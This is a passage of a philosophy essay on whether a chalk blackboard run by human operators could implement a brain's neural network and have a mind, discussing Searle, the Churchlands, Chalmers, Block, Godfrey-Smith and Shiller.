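The Churchlands think it is irrelevant that nobody in the gym understands Chinese, because no neuron understands English either. They also point out that a brain has 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with over a thousand connections each, so a gym with a person for each neuron and each synapse would need at least 10<sup>14</sup> people, more than 10,000 times the Earth's population. If such a crowd matched all the brain's pathways, the Churchlands would expect it to think, as a large, slow and oddly made brain,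 though they aren't certain because their theory of how brains work may be wrong. Searle accepts that the crowd might have mental features that its members lack, but he says that this would have nothing to do with computation.

Searle is right that one person can compute whatever a crowd can, but two systems can compute the same results with different causal organizations. Suppose a single operator updates the three-neuron board from left to right, starting from 011. She turns A on because B and C are both on, and she leaves B on. For C, she has to check whether A is off, but she has just turned it on. If she goes by what she now sees, she turns C off and ends up with 110, although the rule gives 111. To avoid this error, she has to store the old state until she has finished, and the original network has no such store. A functionalist who cares about causal organization could therefore think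 that the gym understands Chinese and the man in the room doesn't. Searle would say that both have only formal structure, so his premise about syntax applies to both.

The Churchlands try to show how untrustworthy that premise is with a parallel argument about light. In 1864, James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The Churchlands imagine a critic who replies that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces are not sufficient for luminance, so electricity and magnetism are not sufficient for light. As proof, the critic moves a magnet around in a dark room, and the room stays dark. But Maxwell was right, and the magnet does produce electromagnetic waves. The room stays dark because their frequency is about 10<sup>15</sup> times too low, so the experiment is not evidence against Maxwell's account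 of light.

Searle thinks the comparison fails because electromagnetism has physical effects that scientists could investigate, whereas we already know everything relevant about 0s and 1s. If the Churchlands mean the physics of the machine that runs the program, he agrees that it might have undiscovered effects, but according to strong AI that physics is irrelevant. Searle's reply leaves out causal organization. On the rule-following board, changing B's mark can change A's next mark. This is a physical fact, and the same fact could hold of a system made of chalk, water or neurons. Functionalists think that minds depend on facts like this. Searle can still appeal to the Chinese room and the water pipes against them, but the Churchlands offered the luminous room as a warning against relying on how such cases look.

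### Storms, milk and causal powers

Searle argues that a simulation of understanding doesn't understand, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave us drenched and a simulation of a fire doesn't burn down the neighbourhood. A simulation, he says, needs only the right inputs and outputs and a program that gets from one to the other, whereas duplicating something requires reproducing what causes it. A simulation of a brain reproduces the formal pattern of its firings but not its power to produce thoughts that are about things. Similarly, he says, simulating the biochemistry of lactation would not produce milk.

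The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s "Chinese Room Argument" lists "brains cause minds" as one of the two key claims in Searle's original argument. In *Can Computers Think?*, Searle combines this claim with his conclusion about programs to argue that brains can't cause minds just by running a program. He adds that anything else that causes a mind must have powers at least equal to the brain's, just as a diesel engine must be as powerful as a petrol engine to drive the same car at the same speed, but it doesn't have to be made of the same material. If Martians turned out to be conscious and to have green slime in their heads, the slime would have the right powers.

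Searle's position is narrower than "machines can't think". He says that brains are machines, and that he has never tried to prove that a computer can't think. He allows that a computer might give off consciousness as it gives off heat, although he considers the idea scientifically out of the question. That consciousness would come from the computer's materials rather than its program. Campero and colleagues sort objections to digital consciousness by their force. The mildest kind rejects computational functionalism, the view that running the right computation is enough for consciousness, but leaves conscious computers possible. Searle's argument about syntax, taken alone, is an objection of this kind, so it doesn't rule out a blackboard that is conscious because of its materials, such as the chalk.

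Churchland and Churchland think that only research can tell us which of the brain's powers matter for an artificial mind. They note that a brain also has the power to smell bad when it rots, and that requiring an artificial mind to have every power of a brain would be like requiring an aeroplane to lay eggs. They describe an artificial retina and cochlea that Carver Mead's group at Caltech built from electronic circuits. These respond to real light and sound as they arrive, and their output is very similar to that of the natural organs, but they contain no neurochemicals. An artificial retina doesn't see anything on its own, but it suggests that a completely different material can do some of what a retina does.

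Chess is another possible comparison, besides Searle's storms and milk. In the 1940s, Alan Turing wrote a chess program for what he called a paper machine, a person who follows written instructions and need not know how to play. If you lose to it, it is awkward to insist that you lost only to a simulation of chess. Understanding might be more like a storm or more like a chess move, and Searle's examples support his position only if we already think it is like a storm.

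People who call the blackboard "only a simulation" may also mean two different things. The copying board is like a weather map that somebody redraws every hour from new observations, so it only records values that something else produced. The rule-following board is like a forecasting model, which runs a process of its own by calculating the next hour's weather from the present hour's. Neither the map nor the model produces rain, which is what matters to Searle. But the rule-following board, like the model, runs its own process, so it may realize the brain's network, or be an instance of it, while the copying board only represents it.

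### Whether the whole system understands

The systems reply is the most common objection to the Chinese room. Its supporters agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but they say he is only one part of a system that does, along with the rule book, the scratch paper and the baskets of symbols. Searle once asked a supporter whether he meant that the room understands Chinese, and the supporter said yes. Applied to the blackboard, the reply would be that the operators and the chalk together understand something that no operator understands alone.

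Searle answers that the man could memorize the rule book and all the symbols, do the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. If he doesn't, Searle says, then the system can't, because it is just a part of him. Some would object that a subsystem within the man understands Chinese without his knowing it. Searle replies that the man's English-speaking side knows that the stories are about hamburgers, while the supposed Chinese side knows only which squiggle follows which. He adds that if an input, an output and a program in between were enough for understanding, the man's stomach might understand things too.

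Several philosophers cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia think that memorizing the program doesn't help Searle's argument. Jack Copeland points out that a part of a person can do what the person can't. Modules in our brains may solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball, although most of us couldn't solve one on paper. David Cole and Ned Block think the man who has memorized the program is more like a case of multiple personality. Cole suggests asking the system in Chinese how tall it is or what it had for breakfast, because the answers won't be about Searle. If the program also answered in Korean, with different memories and opinions, there might seem to be a third person. This leads to the virtual mind reply, which holds that a running program may create a mind distinct from both the man and the whole system. Roger Penrose, who is sympathetic to Searle, finds it very implausible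 that a disembodied understanding could accompany the man's activity without affecting his consciousness.

I think we can say that these replies succeed against the inference from "the man doesn't understand" to "nothing does". 

They don't show that anybody does understand. Searle complains that the only reason to credit the system with understanding is that it gives the right answers. That is a fair complaint against a program like Schank's. It is weaker against a copy of a whole brain's network, because that system also matches, neuron by neuron, the organization of something that does understand.

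Memorizing also changes the system. Suppose one operator at the rule-following board memorizes the rule and the present marks, then works out each new state in her head. If she keeps writing the results on the board, she has turned it into the log version, because her memory now holds the states that the chalk used to hold. Someone who thought that the board and its operators understood something together could therefore say that Searle has replaced their system with a different one, which must be judged separately.

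Searle made a related point in a letter to Daniel Dennett, who quoted it in The New York Review of Books in 1982. Searle wrote that all the paper in the world adds nothing to the powers of the man's brain. Dennett answered that this misunderstands the systems reply, which is a claim about the larger system and doesn't say that the paper improves the man. Similarly, someone can claim that the larger system of blackboard and operators implements the network without claiming that the chalk makes the operators more intelligent.

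### Implementing nothing and lacking a mind

The Chinese room supports the conclusion that the blackboard has no mind, but not the conclusion that it implements nothing. Searle takes for granted that the man in the room is running the program, and describes himself in that role as "simply an instantiation of the computer program". The Stanford Encyclopedia summarizes the argument as follows: if strong AI is true, there is a program that makes anything running it understand Chinese; Searle could run that program without understanding Chinese; so strong AI is false. If he were not running the program, his not understanding Chinese would not count against strong AI.

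In 1991, Jerry Fodor argued that Searle was not running the program in the Chinese room. Fodor thought that a system instantiates a program only if each symbol is the immediate cause of what happens next, with no person in between. Searle called this "perhaps the most desperate" of the criticisms and said that Fodor had given no argument for it. If Fodor is right, the rule-following board doesn't implement the brain's network, because an operator comes between each set of marks and the next. But the Chinese room then also stops being a counterexample to strong AI, so anyone who uses it to argue against the board has to accept that a system can run a program even when a person carries out the steps. There are also intermediate positions. Shiller, for example, suggests that a computer might implement the right organization for consciousness in the wrong way.

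Searle later claimed that computation depends on an observer, using the example of a wall that runs a word processor. This claim does bear on whether the board implements anything. Searle says that when he devised the Chinese room, he assumed that describing a computer in terms of symbols was unproblematic.

But his later claim has an exception for people who consciously follow the rules of a computation. In that case, Searle thinks a program really is at work in the system and helps to explain what happens, whereas an electronic computer only behaves as if it were following rules. The operators of the rule-following board consciously follow the network's rule, and that is why they write 010 after 110. By Searle's own standard, then, the network's program is at work in the board and its operators in a way that it never is in a laptop. In the copying version, the operators follow a different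 rule, which is to write down what the instruments show.

This exception depends on the operators being conscious. If robots replaced them and read, erased and wrote in exactly the same way, Searle would have to say that the program existed only relative to an observer, even though every mark would still depend on the earlier marks. On a causal account like Chalmers's, replacing the people with robots makes no difference to whether the program is implemented.

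### What a verdict on the copying board is worth

Many people who hear about the blackboard picture the copying version and feel sure that it has no mind. This intuition doesn't support Searle's position, because a counterexample to strong AI has to run the right program and still have no mind. The copying board doesn't run the program, since its marks never affect the marks that follow. Functionalists and Searle both expect it to have no mind, so finding that it has none gives us no reason to prefer either view.

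The copying board might still be useful against people who judge minds by behaviour alone. If its marks for the motor neurons controlled a loudspeaker, it would answer questions in Chinese as well as the person whose brain the operators were copying. But Searle says he is claiming that no formal principles inside the machine would be enough, not just that different machines can have the same inputs and outputs. The copying board doesn't have the relevant formal principles.

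To support Searle's premise about syntax, we would need to judge the rule-following board, where the marks do produce one another. That is a harder case, partly because the board would be so slow. If the operators needed an hour to work through one millisecond of brain activity, a second of thought would take them about six weeks. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports disagreement over whether this matters. Dennett thinks speed is essential to intelligence, while Tim Maudlin thinks an extremely slow system could still be conscious. Steven Pinker suspects that slowness misleads us, just as the slowly waved magnet would mislead us about light. If the board seems mindless mainly because it is slow, that impression is not evidence about syntax.

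## The position that board and operators together implement the network

The best case that the board and operators together implement the network concerns the rule-following version. It starts with an example set inside a skull, which the philosopher John Haugeland put to Searle in a 1980 commentary on the Chinese room.

### Haugeland's demon

Haugeland imagined a woman who speaks Chinese and whose neurons have a thin coating that stops them from firing. A tiny, extremely fast demon lives in her skull. Whenever a neuron would have fired, the demon stimulates the neurons next to it just as the missing signal would have, so her conversation carries on as before. Haugeland argued that she would still understand Chinese, even though her neurons had lost the causal powers that Searle thinks matter and the demon that now has those powers understands only English.

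In his printed answer, Searle accepted nearly all of this. He agreed that the woman would understand Chinese and objected only to the claim about her neurons, which he said still have the right powers and "just need some help from the demon". He added that needing somebody to massage his head to wake him each morning wouldn't show that his brain lacked the capacity for consciousness. For Searle, the demon must work at a low enough level to reproduce the causes of understanding, not merely describe them.

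This answer supports the view that the board and its operators together implement the network. Fodor denied that a system runs a program if a person intervenes between one symbol and the next. In Haugeland's thought experiment, a demon intervenes between each neuron and the next in a woman's brain, and Searle still thinks that she understands.

Commenting on Searle's article in the 1981 anthology *The Mind's I*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter found it odd that Searle tells us to listen to the man in the Chinese room and ignore the Chinese answers, but with the demon, he listens to the woman and ignores the demon. Hofstadter suggests imagining her brain enlarged to the size of the Earth and slowed down until an ordinary person could do the demon's job. Her synapses would then correspond to Searle's bits of paper, and stimulating them would correspond to writing symbols. If she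 understood Chinese before, it is hard to see why a change of size and speed should stop her.

Searle can reply that an enormous brain still consists of neurons. Hofstadter's demon also does less than the operators at the blackboard. In Hofstadter's story, each neuron still adds up its own inputs and gets ready to signal, and the demon only delivers the result. The operators have to do the adding as well, because chalk marks can't. To extend the argument from the demon to the board, someone has to show that a helper can also take over the neuron's own work.

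### From neurons to slips of paper

Chalmers argues for this position in *The Conscious Mind*, using the idea of a demon running around inside the skull, which he credits to Haugeland. He starts with a Chinese speaker looking at a red apple and changes the speaker's brain a little at a time.

1. A tiny demon replaces one neuron. When the neighbouring neurons stimulate it, it works out what the old neuron would have done and stimulates the next neurons accordingly. More demons take over until billions of them fill the skull, signalling to one another and to the senses and muscles. (If they wouldn't fit, they can sit outside and use radios.)
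2. One demon takes over the jobs of two neighbours. It records the state of each neuron on a slip of paper at that neuron's location and updates each slip according to the signals that arrive and what the other slip says.
3. The merging continues until there is one demon and billions of slips, each lying where its neuron used to be. The demon dashes around the skull, reading slips and rewriting their neighbours.

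The final system is a copy of the one in the Chinese room, with the papers spread through a skull.

With the three-neuron network, the demon would find slips reading 010 and rewrite them as 001. If somebody had changed A's slip to 1 beforehand, the demon would have written 010 instead, so the slips pass the alteration test as the rule-following board does.

Chalmers holds that the slips affect one another in the same pattern as the neurons did. One slip affects the demon, which then changes another slip, so the first slip still causes the change in the second. He thinks this causal pattern among the slips gives rise to the experience of the apple. The demon is only "a kind of causal facilitator", and a simple look-up table could do its job. In his view, the slow pace and the conscious helper in Searle's story make it easy to miss that the papers form a working system rather than just a heap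 of symbols.

### Organizational invariance

Chalmers gets from a causal pattern to a mind through a principle he calls organizational invariance. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) defines a system's functional organization by how many components it has, which states each component can be in, and how those states and the system's outputs depend on earlier states and inputs. According to the principle, any system that shares a conscious system's organization at a fine enough grain has exactly the same kind of experiences. The grain must be fine enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably sufficient in a brain. The two systems must also be in corresponding states. Otherwise the principle would absurdly imply that a sleeping twin with your organization has your waking experiences.

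The principle concerns the laws of nature, not logical possibility. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that it could be true even if those laws allowed only neurons and similar cells to have the required organization. In that case, it would not apply to the blackboard. The principle implies that a board with the brain's organization would have the brain's experiences, but someone still has to show that a board can have that organization.

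A board with only 0s and 1s might not be detailed enough. What a neuron does next depends partly on how close it is to firing, and a 0 doesn't record that. Chalmers lets each component have as many values as turn out to matter, and adds components for any other parts of the brain that play a role. So the operators might have to write a more detailed number for each neuron instead of a 0 or 1, and keep marks for other cells too.

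### Fading and dancing qualia

Chalmers supports the principle with two arguments, which he first makes about silicon chips replacing neurons and then extends to demons. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.

The fading qualia argument starts by supposing that a brain made of demons feels nothing. You are at a basketball game, watching players in bright red and yellow uniforms, while demons replace your neurons one by one. Each demon does what its neuron did, so you go on cheering and describing the colours as before. If you have no experience by the end, then your experience either vanished all at once or faded.

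If experience vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron would wipe out a whole field of experience, and putting the neuron back would restore it. Chalmers says that no known fundamental law has jumps like that. If experience faded, a person he calls Joe, partway through the series of replacements, would look at uniforms and see a tepid pink while sincerely insisting that they are bright red. Joe would complain about the noise when all he hears is a distant rumble. He would be healthy and reason as well as you do, yet be wrong about almost everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes that experience would not fade.

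Searle imagines the middle of the series differently. In his version, the patient realizes that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head could constitute this horrified thought. The remaining neurons and the replacements are all doing what they would have done anyway, so there is no process that could be the new belief.

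The fading argument doesn't exclude the possibility that a demon brain sees blue where you see red, but the dancing qualia argument is meant to. Suppose that replacing all your neurons would turn red into blue. Then somewhere in the series there must be two brains that differ in at most a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences, because there is no way to get from red to blue in ten unnoticeable jumps. Now surgeons build the replacement for that tenth and install it in your head as a spare, with a switch. Each time they flip the switch, the apple on your desk should change colour or change back. But both circuits send the same signals to the rest of your brain, so you wouldn't react to the changes or even notice them, though you were looking straight at the apple. Chalmers thinks that this is even harder to believe than Joe's case.

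Both arguments apply again when the demons merge. If experience disappeared as billions of demons were reduced to one, some crew along the way would be running a Joe. A single fast demon with a set of slips could also serve as the spare circuit behind the switch. But some functionalists reject the merging step because they accept an integrity constraint, which requires the things filling a network's roles to be suitably unified and to play those roles themselves.

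Chalmers offers these as plausibility arguments, not proofs. His evidence that rational people don't make mistakes like Joe's comes from familiar cases, all involving ordinary brains. Joe's brain is not ordinary, and whether that matters is the point in dispute. Still, anyone who thinks the material matters has to say what Joe experiences, and both available answers are hard to accept.

### From slips to chalk

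Replacing the slips with chalk marks changes little. The network's rule doesn't depend on where the neurons are, so the demon could lay the slips on a table outside the skull, provided it kept track of which neuron each one stood for. It could then write the same values on a blackboard. Sharing the work among several operators only undoes some of the merging of many demons into one. Chalmers also connects his demon to a robot body, so the operators would have to update the marks for the sensory neurons as signals came in and send out commands based on the marks for the motor neurons. With that addition, his argument applies to the rule-following board if it applies to the slips.

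Chalmers's argument doesn't cover the copying version, in which the demon fills in each slip by watching a second, living brain. The argument depends on the demon and the slips affecting each other, but in this version the slips don't affect the demon.

Chalmers's remark that a look-up table could do the demon's job does not cover the replay version. The table he needs has a line for every combination of marks that the demon might find. A script has only one line for each moment, and an operator can follow it without looking at the board.

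In the log version, the calculation away from the board might itself implement the network. Chalmers discusses a demon with an enormous memory that learns the rules and the contents of every slip, so that it no longer needs the paper. He thinks that billions of locations in its memory would then affect one another as the slips once did. If the demon learned the slips gradually, the structure would move from the skull into its memory while the experience stayed the same. An operator with a memory like that could implement the brain's network while running the log version, but the board still wouldn't implement it.

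### Why no replacement is exact

All of this assumes that each replacement does exactly what the neuron did. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, doubts that this makes sense. In his view, systems made of different materials can be functionally similar to some degree, but they cannot be perfect functional duplicates. His simplest example is timing. A replacement part might respond a millisecond late, or two processes that used to run in step might drift slightly apart. These are differences in what the system does, not only in what it is made of. They add up as more parts are replaced, and they eventually show in behaviour. The person in the chair then no longer does everything as before, and we have no guarantee that the experience is unchanged.

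Godfrey-Smith, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, applies this to Chalmers's definition. Chalmers picks the level of detail fine enough to fix a system's behavioural dispositions, but dispositions can also be described more coarsely or more finely. Two people can both be disposed to catch a ball while differing in when they move and how much their movements vary. So the definition doesn't pick out a single level. The surgeons' switching between a brain circuit and its spare would also cause some change in thought and behaviour, if we looked closely enough.

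Chalmers has an answer, which he first gave to the objection that brains are too continuous for a digital copy. Brains are noisy, so none of our mental capacities can depend on more precision than the noise allows. Suppose that random fluctuations swamp everything beyond the tenth decimal place. A copy accurate to ten places, or to twenty to be safe, will sometimes do something the original didn't do, but it will be something the original might have done if the noise had been slightly different. Operators at a blackboard could also give the copy its own noise by rolling dice.

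Chalmers raised this answer when Godfrey-Smith presented his 2023 paper as a talk. In a note added afterwards, Godfrey-Smith agrees that noise matters but counts it as one more functional feature of living systems. He adds that neurons change through their own activity and don't respond to the same stimulus in the same way twice. The rule the brain follows is therefore always changing, and small differences compound over time, which comparing single operations doesn't reveal.

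The operators could handle a shifting rule by following a further rule for how it shifts. They would then need marks for the strengths of the connections as well as for the neurons, and by the Churchlands' figures there are about 10<sup>14</sup> connections. It is also unclear how much small differences weaken the fading argument. If Joe announces that the uniforms are bright red a millisecond later than you would have, it is no easier to believe that he is mistaken about his experience. Godfrey-Smith's objection is stronger if the differences are large enough to change what Joe thinks, because then he may notice that something is wrong. Godfrey-Smith claims only that the replacement arguments fail to show that a copy in another material would have experience, not that it must lack it. He more or less agrees with Ned Block that these arguments beg the question.

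Godfrey-Smith also suspects that experience depends on the combination of signals between cells and the nervous system's large-scale electrical rhythms, and a copy might leave out the rhythms. He describes an experiment in which Martyna Grabowska and her colleagues showed fruit flies a large object and a small one that flickered at different rates. Flies usually prefer larger objects, and their brain activity matched the large object's flicker more closely. When the researchers switched on a reward circuit in the fly's brain to make the small object more attractive, a faster rhythm, of 20 to 30 cycles a second, synchronized with the small object's flicker instead. Godfrey-Smith thinks that an artificial mind would need something physically like these patterns. Operators could calculate such a rhythm and write it on the board, but the board would not physically have one.

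### 2.7 million years for one second

Noise might have made a brain respond a millisecond later, but it could not have slowed the brain as much as the blackboard slows the network. If an operator rewrites one mark per second, and there is one mark for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons, a step that covers one millisecond of the network's activity takes thousands of years.

| Operators | Time for one step | Time for one second of brain activity |
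|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,700 years | 2.7 million years |
| 1 million | 1 day | 2.7 years |
| 8 billion | 11 seconds | 3 hours |
| 86 billion | 1 second | 17 minutes |

These figures are generous, because a neuron has a thousand or more inputs. A single operator who needed a second to read each input would take at least 2.7 billion years to work through one second of brain activity.

On Chalmers's definition, slowness alone can't stop the board from implementing the network, because each state has to cause the next one reliably but has no deadline for doing so. We treat ordinary programs the same way. Microsoft Word runs faster on one machine than on another, as Godfrey-Smith remarks, but it runs on both. An even slowdown also preserves much of the timing inside the network. Two neurons that fired together still fire in the same step, and a process that took twice as long as another still takes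 twice as many steps. If each step represents a millisecond, smaller differences in timing are lost, but the operators could use steps of a tenth of a millisecond and take ten times as long.

Slowness can still undermine implementation indirectly. With one operator, each mark has to stay legible for about 2,700 years, and every successor has to apply the rule in the same way. Chalk can smudge in that time, and the way people apply the rule can change, so the transitions might not be reliable enough to count as implementing the network.

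A slow board would also have trouble interacting with the world. If it controlled a robot and someone threw the robot a ball, the ball would land before the operator had rewritten more than a few marks. To react in time, the board would need surroundings that ran 86 trillion times more slowly than ours, or a simulated world that the operators computed on another board. If the organization that matters includes being able to catch a ball in time, a board in our world lacks part of that organization.

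The board might also implement the network and still be too slow for experience. Chalmers accepts that some things depend on speed. A large set of billiard balls that very slowly went through the causal pattern of a hurricane would not be a hurricane. He thinks experience is different because it depends only on organization. The dancing qualia argument can't test this directly, since nobody could wire a circuit that takes 2,700 years per step into a brain that takes a millisecond. Chalmers admits this is a loophole, but replies that we could run the test on a sped-up copy of the slow system, and that it would be arbitrary if a change of speed altered experience when no other change that preserved the organization did.

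The fading argument can be extended to the difference in speed between a brain and the board. Suppose a person's brain consists of fast demons, and the demons, the person's body and everything nearby are slowed down in stages, so that each step takes one per cent longer than before. About 3,200 such changes would bring the person down to the speed of a board with one operator. At every stage, the person would describe the same apple in the same words. If the experience faded along the way, the person would become a slow Joe, wrong about the experience and unable to find out. Someone who counts timing as part of function, as Godfrey-Smith does, can reply that each slowdown changed the person's organization. But the timing of each event relative to the others has stayed the same, so anyone who gives this reply needs to explain why absolute speed should matter.

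### Whose mind it would be

If the rule-following board had a mind, that mind would not belong to any of the operators. An operator could be bored while the board looked at a red apple. Chalmers says that attributing the system's experiences to the demon is a serious confusion of levels. If a small conscious creature replaced one of your neurons, Chalmers wouldn't expect your experience to change much, and you wouldn't feel what the creature felt. The operators are in the creature's position. They have to read and write reliably, but their experience of doing so doesn't affect the marks.

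This position is the systems reply with a supporting argument, and it explains why asking the operators can't show whether the whole system understands Chinese. If the marks controlled a loudspeaker, the operators could say in English that they understood no Chinese while the loudspeaker played a message in Chinese claiming perfect understanding. Both reports could be true. Chalmers takes the same view of the demon that memorizes everything, describing the case as two mental systems in one physical space.

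If the operators took their starting marks from a particular person's brain, organizational invariance implies that the new mind's experiences would be just like those the person would have had in the same situation. The new mind would seem to remember that person's childhood and would probably believe it was that person. The principle doesn't settle whether the belief would be true, because it concerns only what the experiences are like.

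An operator also would not live to see the mind do anything. Somebody who wrote one mark every second for 40 years, without sleeping, would finish about 1.5 per cent of one step, which is roughly 15 millionths of a second of the other mind's life.

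## The position that the network's parts must do their own work

Hilary Putnam's early statement of functionalism included a condition that might disqualify any system run partly by people, including the rule-following board, because its operators already have minds of their own. Other philosophers who accept that minds depend on organization object instead that the chalk does nothing until somebody acts on it.

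### Putnam's clause

Putnam, in *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), proposed that being in pain is a functional state of a whole organism. A Description of a system, in his sense, is a true statement that the system's states are related to one another, and to its inputs and outputs, as a given machine table specifies. Anything that can feel pain must have a Description of a suitable kind, but must not have "a decomposition into parts which separately possess Descriptions" of that kind. Putnam's one-sentence explanation is that this condition rules out swarms of bees as single pain feelers. If each bee has the right organization for pain, the swarm does not count as another creature in pain.

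The operators can feel pain, so the board and its operators together look rather like a swarm. The clause doesn't exclude the board alone, because it contains no people, but without the operators the board never changes from 010.

### Little men and a state card

Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), describes a robot that the clause seems designed to exclude. Its body looks like yours from the outside. Inside its hollow head, the sensory nerves light up a bank of lamps, and buttons control the muscles. A card on a bulletin board shows a letter for the system's current state. Little men in the head each carry out one line of the machine table. For example, when the card shows G and a certain lamp comes on, one man presses a certain button and changes the card to M, and he does nothing else.

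Block's case is close to the rule-following board, since in both people read a posted state, apply a rule and post the next state. But Block's card has one symbol for the whole state, while the blackboard has a mark for every neuron. For the three-neuron network, Block's case would need eight possible letters for the card and eight little men in the head, three of whom would have nothing to do in a run starting from 010. The card fails Chalmers's requirement of separate parts for separate neurons, because no part of it corresponds to neuron A. The blackboard meets that requirement, so anyone who wants to exclude it needs another reason.

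Block then replaces the little men with a billion citizens of China, who control the body by radio for an hour and read the current state from letters on satellites. Later writers usually have each citizen play one neuron. Block mentions a version with one little man per neuron only in an endnote, and says that intuition seems to fail in that case.

Block doubts that the robot or the nation has experiences. If they don't, having the right functional state isn't enough for experience. He admits that such intuitions are unreliable, and that a lump of grey tissue doesn't seem likely to have experiences either. But we know that brains can have experiences because we have brains, and we have no such knowledge about systems made of little men. He adds that the robot's designers built it to mimic us, which explains its screams better than pain does. The same explanation would apply to screams from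 a blackboard with a loudspeaker, if the operators set it up to match somebody's brain.

### Spaceships the size of electrons

Block nevertheless rejects Putnam's clause, which he considers an ad hoc way of getting rid of awkward cases. If the clause excludes a system only when all its parts have minds, it doesn't exclude the robot, whose mechanical body has no mind, or the board and its operators, because the chalk has no mind. If a single part with a mind is enough to exclude a system, the clause implies that pregnant women and people with sentient parasites can't feel pain.

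A more careful version would exclude a system only if parts that have minds play a crucial role in giving it its organization. This would exclude the systems run by the little men and the operators. Block objects by imagining a region of the universe where matter is infinitely divisible and people can be far smaller than an electron. They build spaceships the size of our elementary particles and fly them so as to mimic carbon, oxygen and other elements. You settle there, unaware of this, and eat and breathe the imitation elements. After a few years, your body consists mostly of these crewed ships. Your synapses work exactly as before, and Block thinks you would feel pain as before, though your organization now depends on billions of other minds.

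Block's endnotes give more ordinary examples. Surgeons sometimes cut the connection between the two halves of a brain to control epilepsy, and the results suggest that each half has the organization of a sentient being. A single neuron might even have the same organization as some species of insect. If so, Putnam's clause could imply that we don't feel pain. Block says that rewriting the clause to exclude the little men but not the spaceship crews would be "a most ad hoc maneuver".

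Block suggests that what matters is how the minds of the parts contribute to the working of the whole. The crews change only your microphysics, and no neurologist could detect them, while the little men replace your psychology and your neurons. The operators are more like the little men, because they do what neurons do. But a board with a mark for each neuron is close to the case in Block's endnote, which resembles you in its psychological mechanisms and, in a very abstract way, in its neural ones. So Block doesn't firmly rule against the board.

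### A microbe's view

David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson defend functionalism against the nation of China in *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, a chapter of their textbook. They think the nation seems mindless because it is so much bigger than we are that we can't see it as one thing. An intelligent being the size of a microbe, travelling through a human brain, would see widely spaced objects exchanging simple signals. Its philosophers might wrongly insist that there could be no intelligence there.

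In that chapter, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson defend only the claim that the nation could have states such as beliefs and desires, and they leave feeling for later. They also require the system to have a body. A population that ran the brain's program with no natural connection to the world would only be doing calculations, and on their view the same would be true of a blackboard with no robot attached. But they allow a system to depend on somebody else's mind. In their version of the Chinese room, a man called Tex does the calculations for Lin, who speaks Cantonese and has a robot body. If Tex memorizes the book of instructions, the two share a brain. Lin is still a separate person, though she depends on Tex staying well and willing to do the calculations.

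Size explains only part of what is odd about the blackboard. Even on a smaller board, the chalk marks wouldn't act on each other. A microbe in a brain would see cells setting off other cells, while a microbe on the board would see chalk lying still until something enormous wiped it away.

### Shiller's account of implementation

Shiller uses this difference to formulate a possible condition on implementation. He starts with what he calls the Satisfaction Account. On this account, a functional organization is a set of claims about unnamed parts and states, such as "if part A is in state X and part B is in state Y, part A will go into state U". To apply the claims, we need a carving, a scheme for dividing a system into parts and deciding which states they are in. In the account's most liberal form, a system implements the organization if at least one carving makes all the claims true.

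Carvings can be strange. Philosophers talk about incars, which are cars inside garages. When you drive an incar out, it ceases to exist and an outcar replaces it. A carving also doesn't have to pick out solid objects. We can divide an economy into companies, even though which companies exist depends on paperwork, laws and people's intentions. Shiller thinks allowing such carvings makes it easier for a computer to have the right organization, but it also means that some very odd systems have it.

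One example is the yearly brain atlas, whose editors work out each edition from the last. Another is the Brain Pointer, a vast wall of frozen human brains, one in every possible state. A computer compares the brains until it finds one whose state could follow the present one, then moves an arrow to it. For the three-neuron network, eight blackboards with permanent marks would be enough, with somebody moving an arrow between them, for instance from 010 to 001. The Number Mapper stores a brain's whole state as a single number and looks up the next number in a table. The Mirror Grid, a set of numbered mirrors facing another mirror, resembles Chalmers's three-region system because each cell comes to reflect the grid's entire history.

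Each of these has the organization of a human brain if it is carved into parts in a certain way, but Shiller finds it plausible that none is conscious. He concludes that functionalists need to restrict which carvings count. The restrictions he considers all require some kind of integrity, meaning that the things filling a network's roles should be cohesive and exist independently of those roles. Several of these restrictions are relevant to a blackboard that is updated by people outside it.

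| Constraint | What it requires | The rule-following board |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Where we look for one part does not depend on the states of the others | Meets it, since A's mark is always in A's place |
| Separateness | No material underlies two parts at once | The marks meet it, but a shared operator would not if she counted as part of every neuron |
| Low material complexity | A simple relation holds between the material and the states | Meets it, since a 1 means firing |
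| Contrast | We can tell the parts apart without tracing how the system works | Doubtful, since A's mark looks like any other and only its use makes it A's |
| Continuity | The same material underlies a part over time | Fails if the part is the chalk, but not if it is the patch of board |
| Causal integration | The parts produce their changes of state themselves | Fails, since operators make every change |

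### Chalk that waits

Causal integration is the most serious problem for the board. Shiller says that where it is missing, the materials underlying the parts are "passive rather than active", and some other mechanism transforms them. A chalk mark has no disposition to change another mark, whereas a neuron releases chemicals that directly affect its neighbours.

The marks still affect what comes next, as the alteration test shows. But a red traffic light also affects cars, and it has no power to stop them itself. It works because drivers respond to it. Similarly, B's mark affects A's next mark only because an operator knows how to respond to B's mark.

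When a single operator does all the updating, all five influences among the three neurons on the board pass through her. If she faints, they all stop, whereas damage to a connection between two neurons would leave the other connections working. Chalmers calls such a go-between a causal facilitator and thinks that the pattern of influences among the marks still holds. Someone who accepts causal integration can reply that the pattern belongs to the facilitator's behaviour, which the marks only prompt.

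Shiller uses another imaginary machine, the Brain Transducer, to support causal integration and continuity. It dismantles a frozen brain and builds a new one, also frozen, from different atoms, in the state the old brain would have reached next. The new brain is then fed into the machine, and the process repeats. His intuition is that the resulting series of brains would not be conscious, although its states would match those of somebody having an experience. The operators do much the same when they erase one set of marks from the blackboard and write the next.

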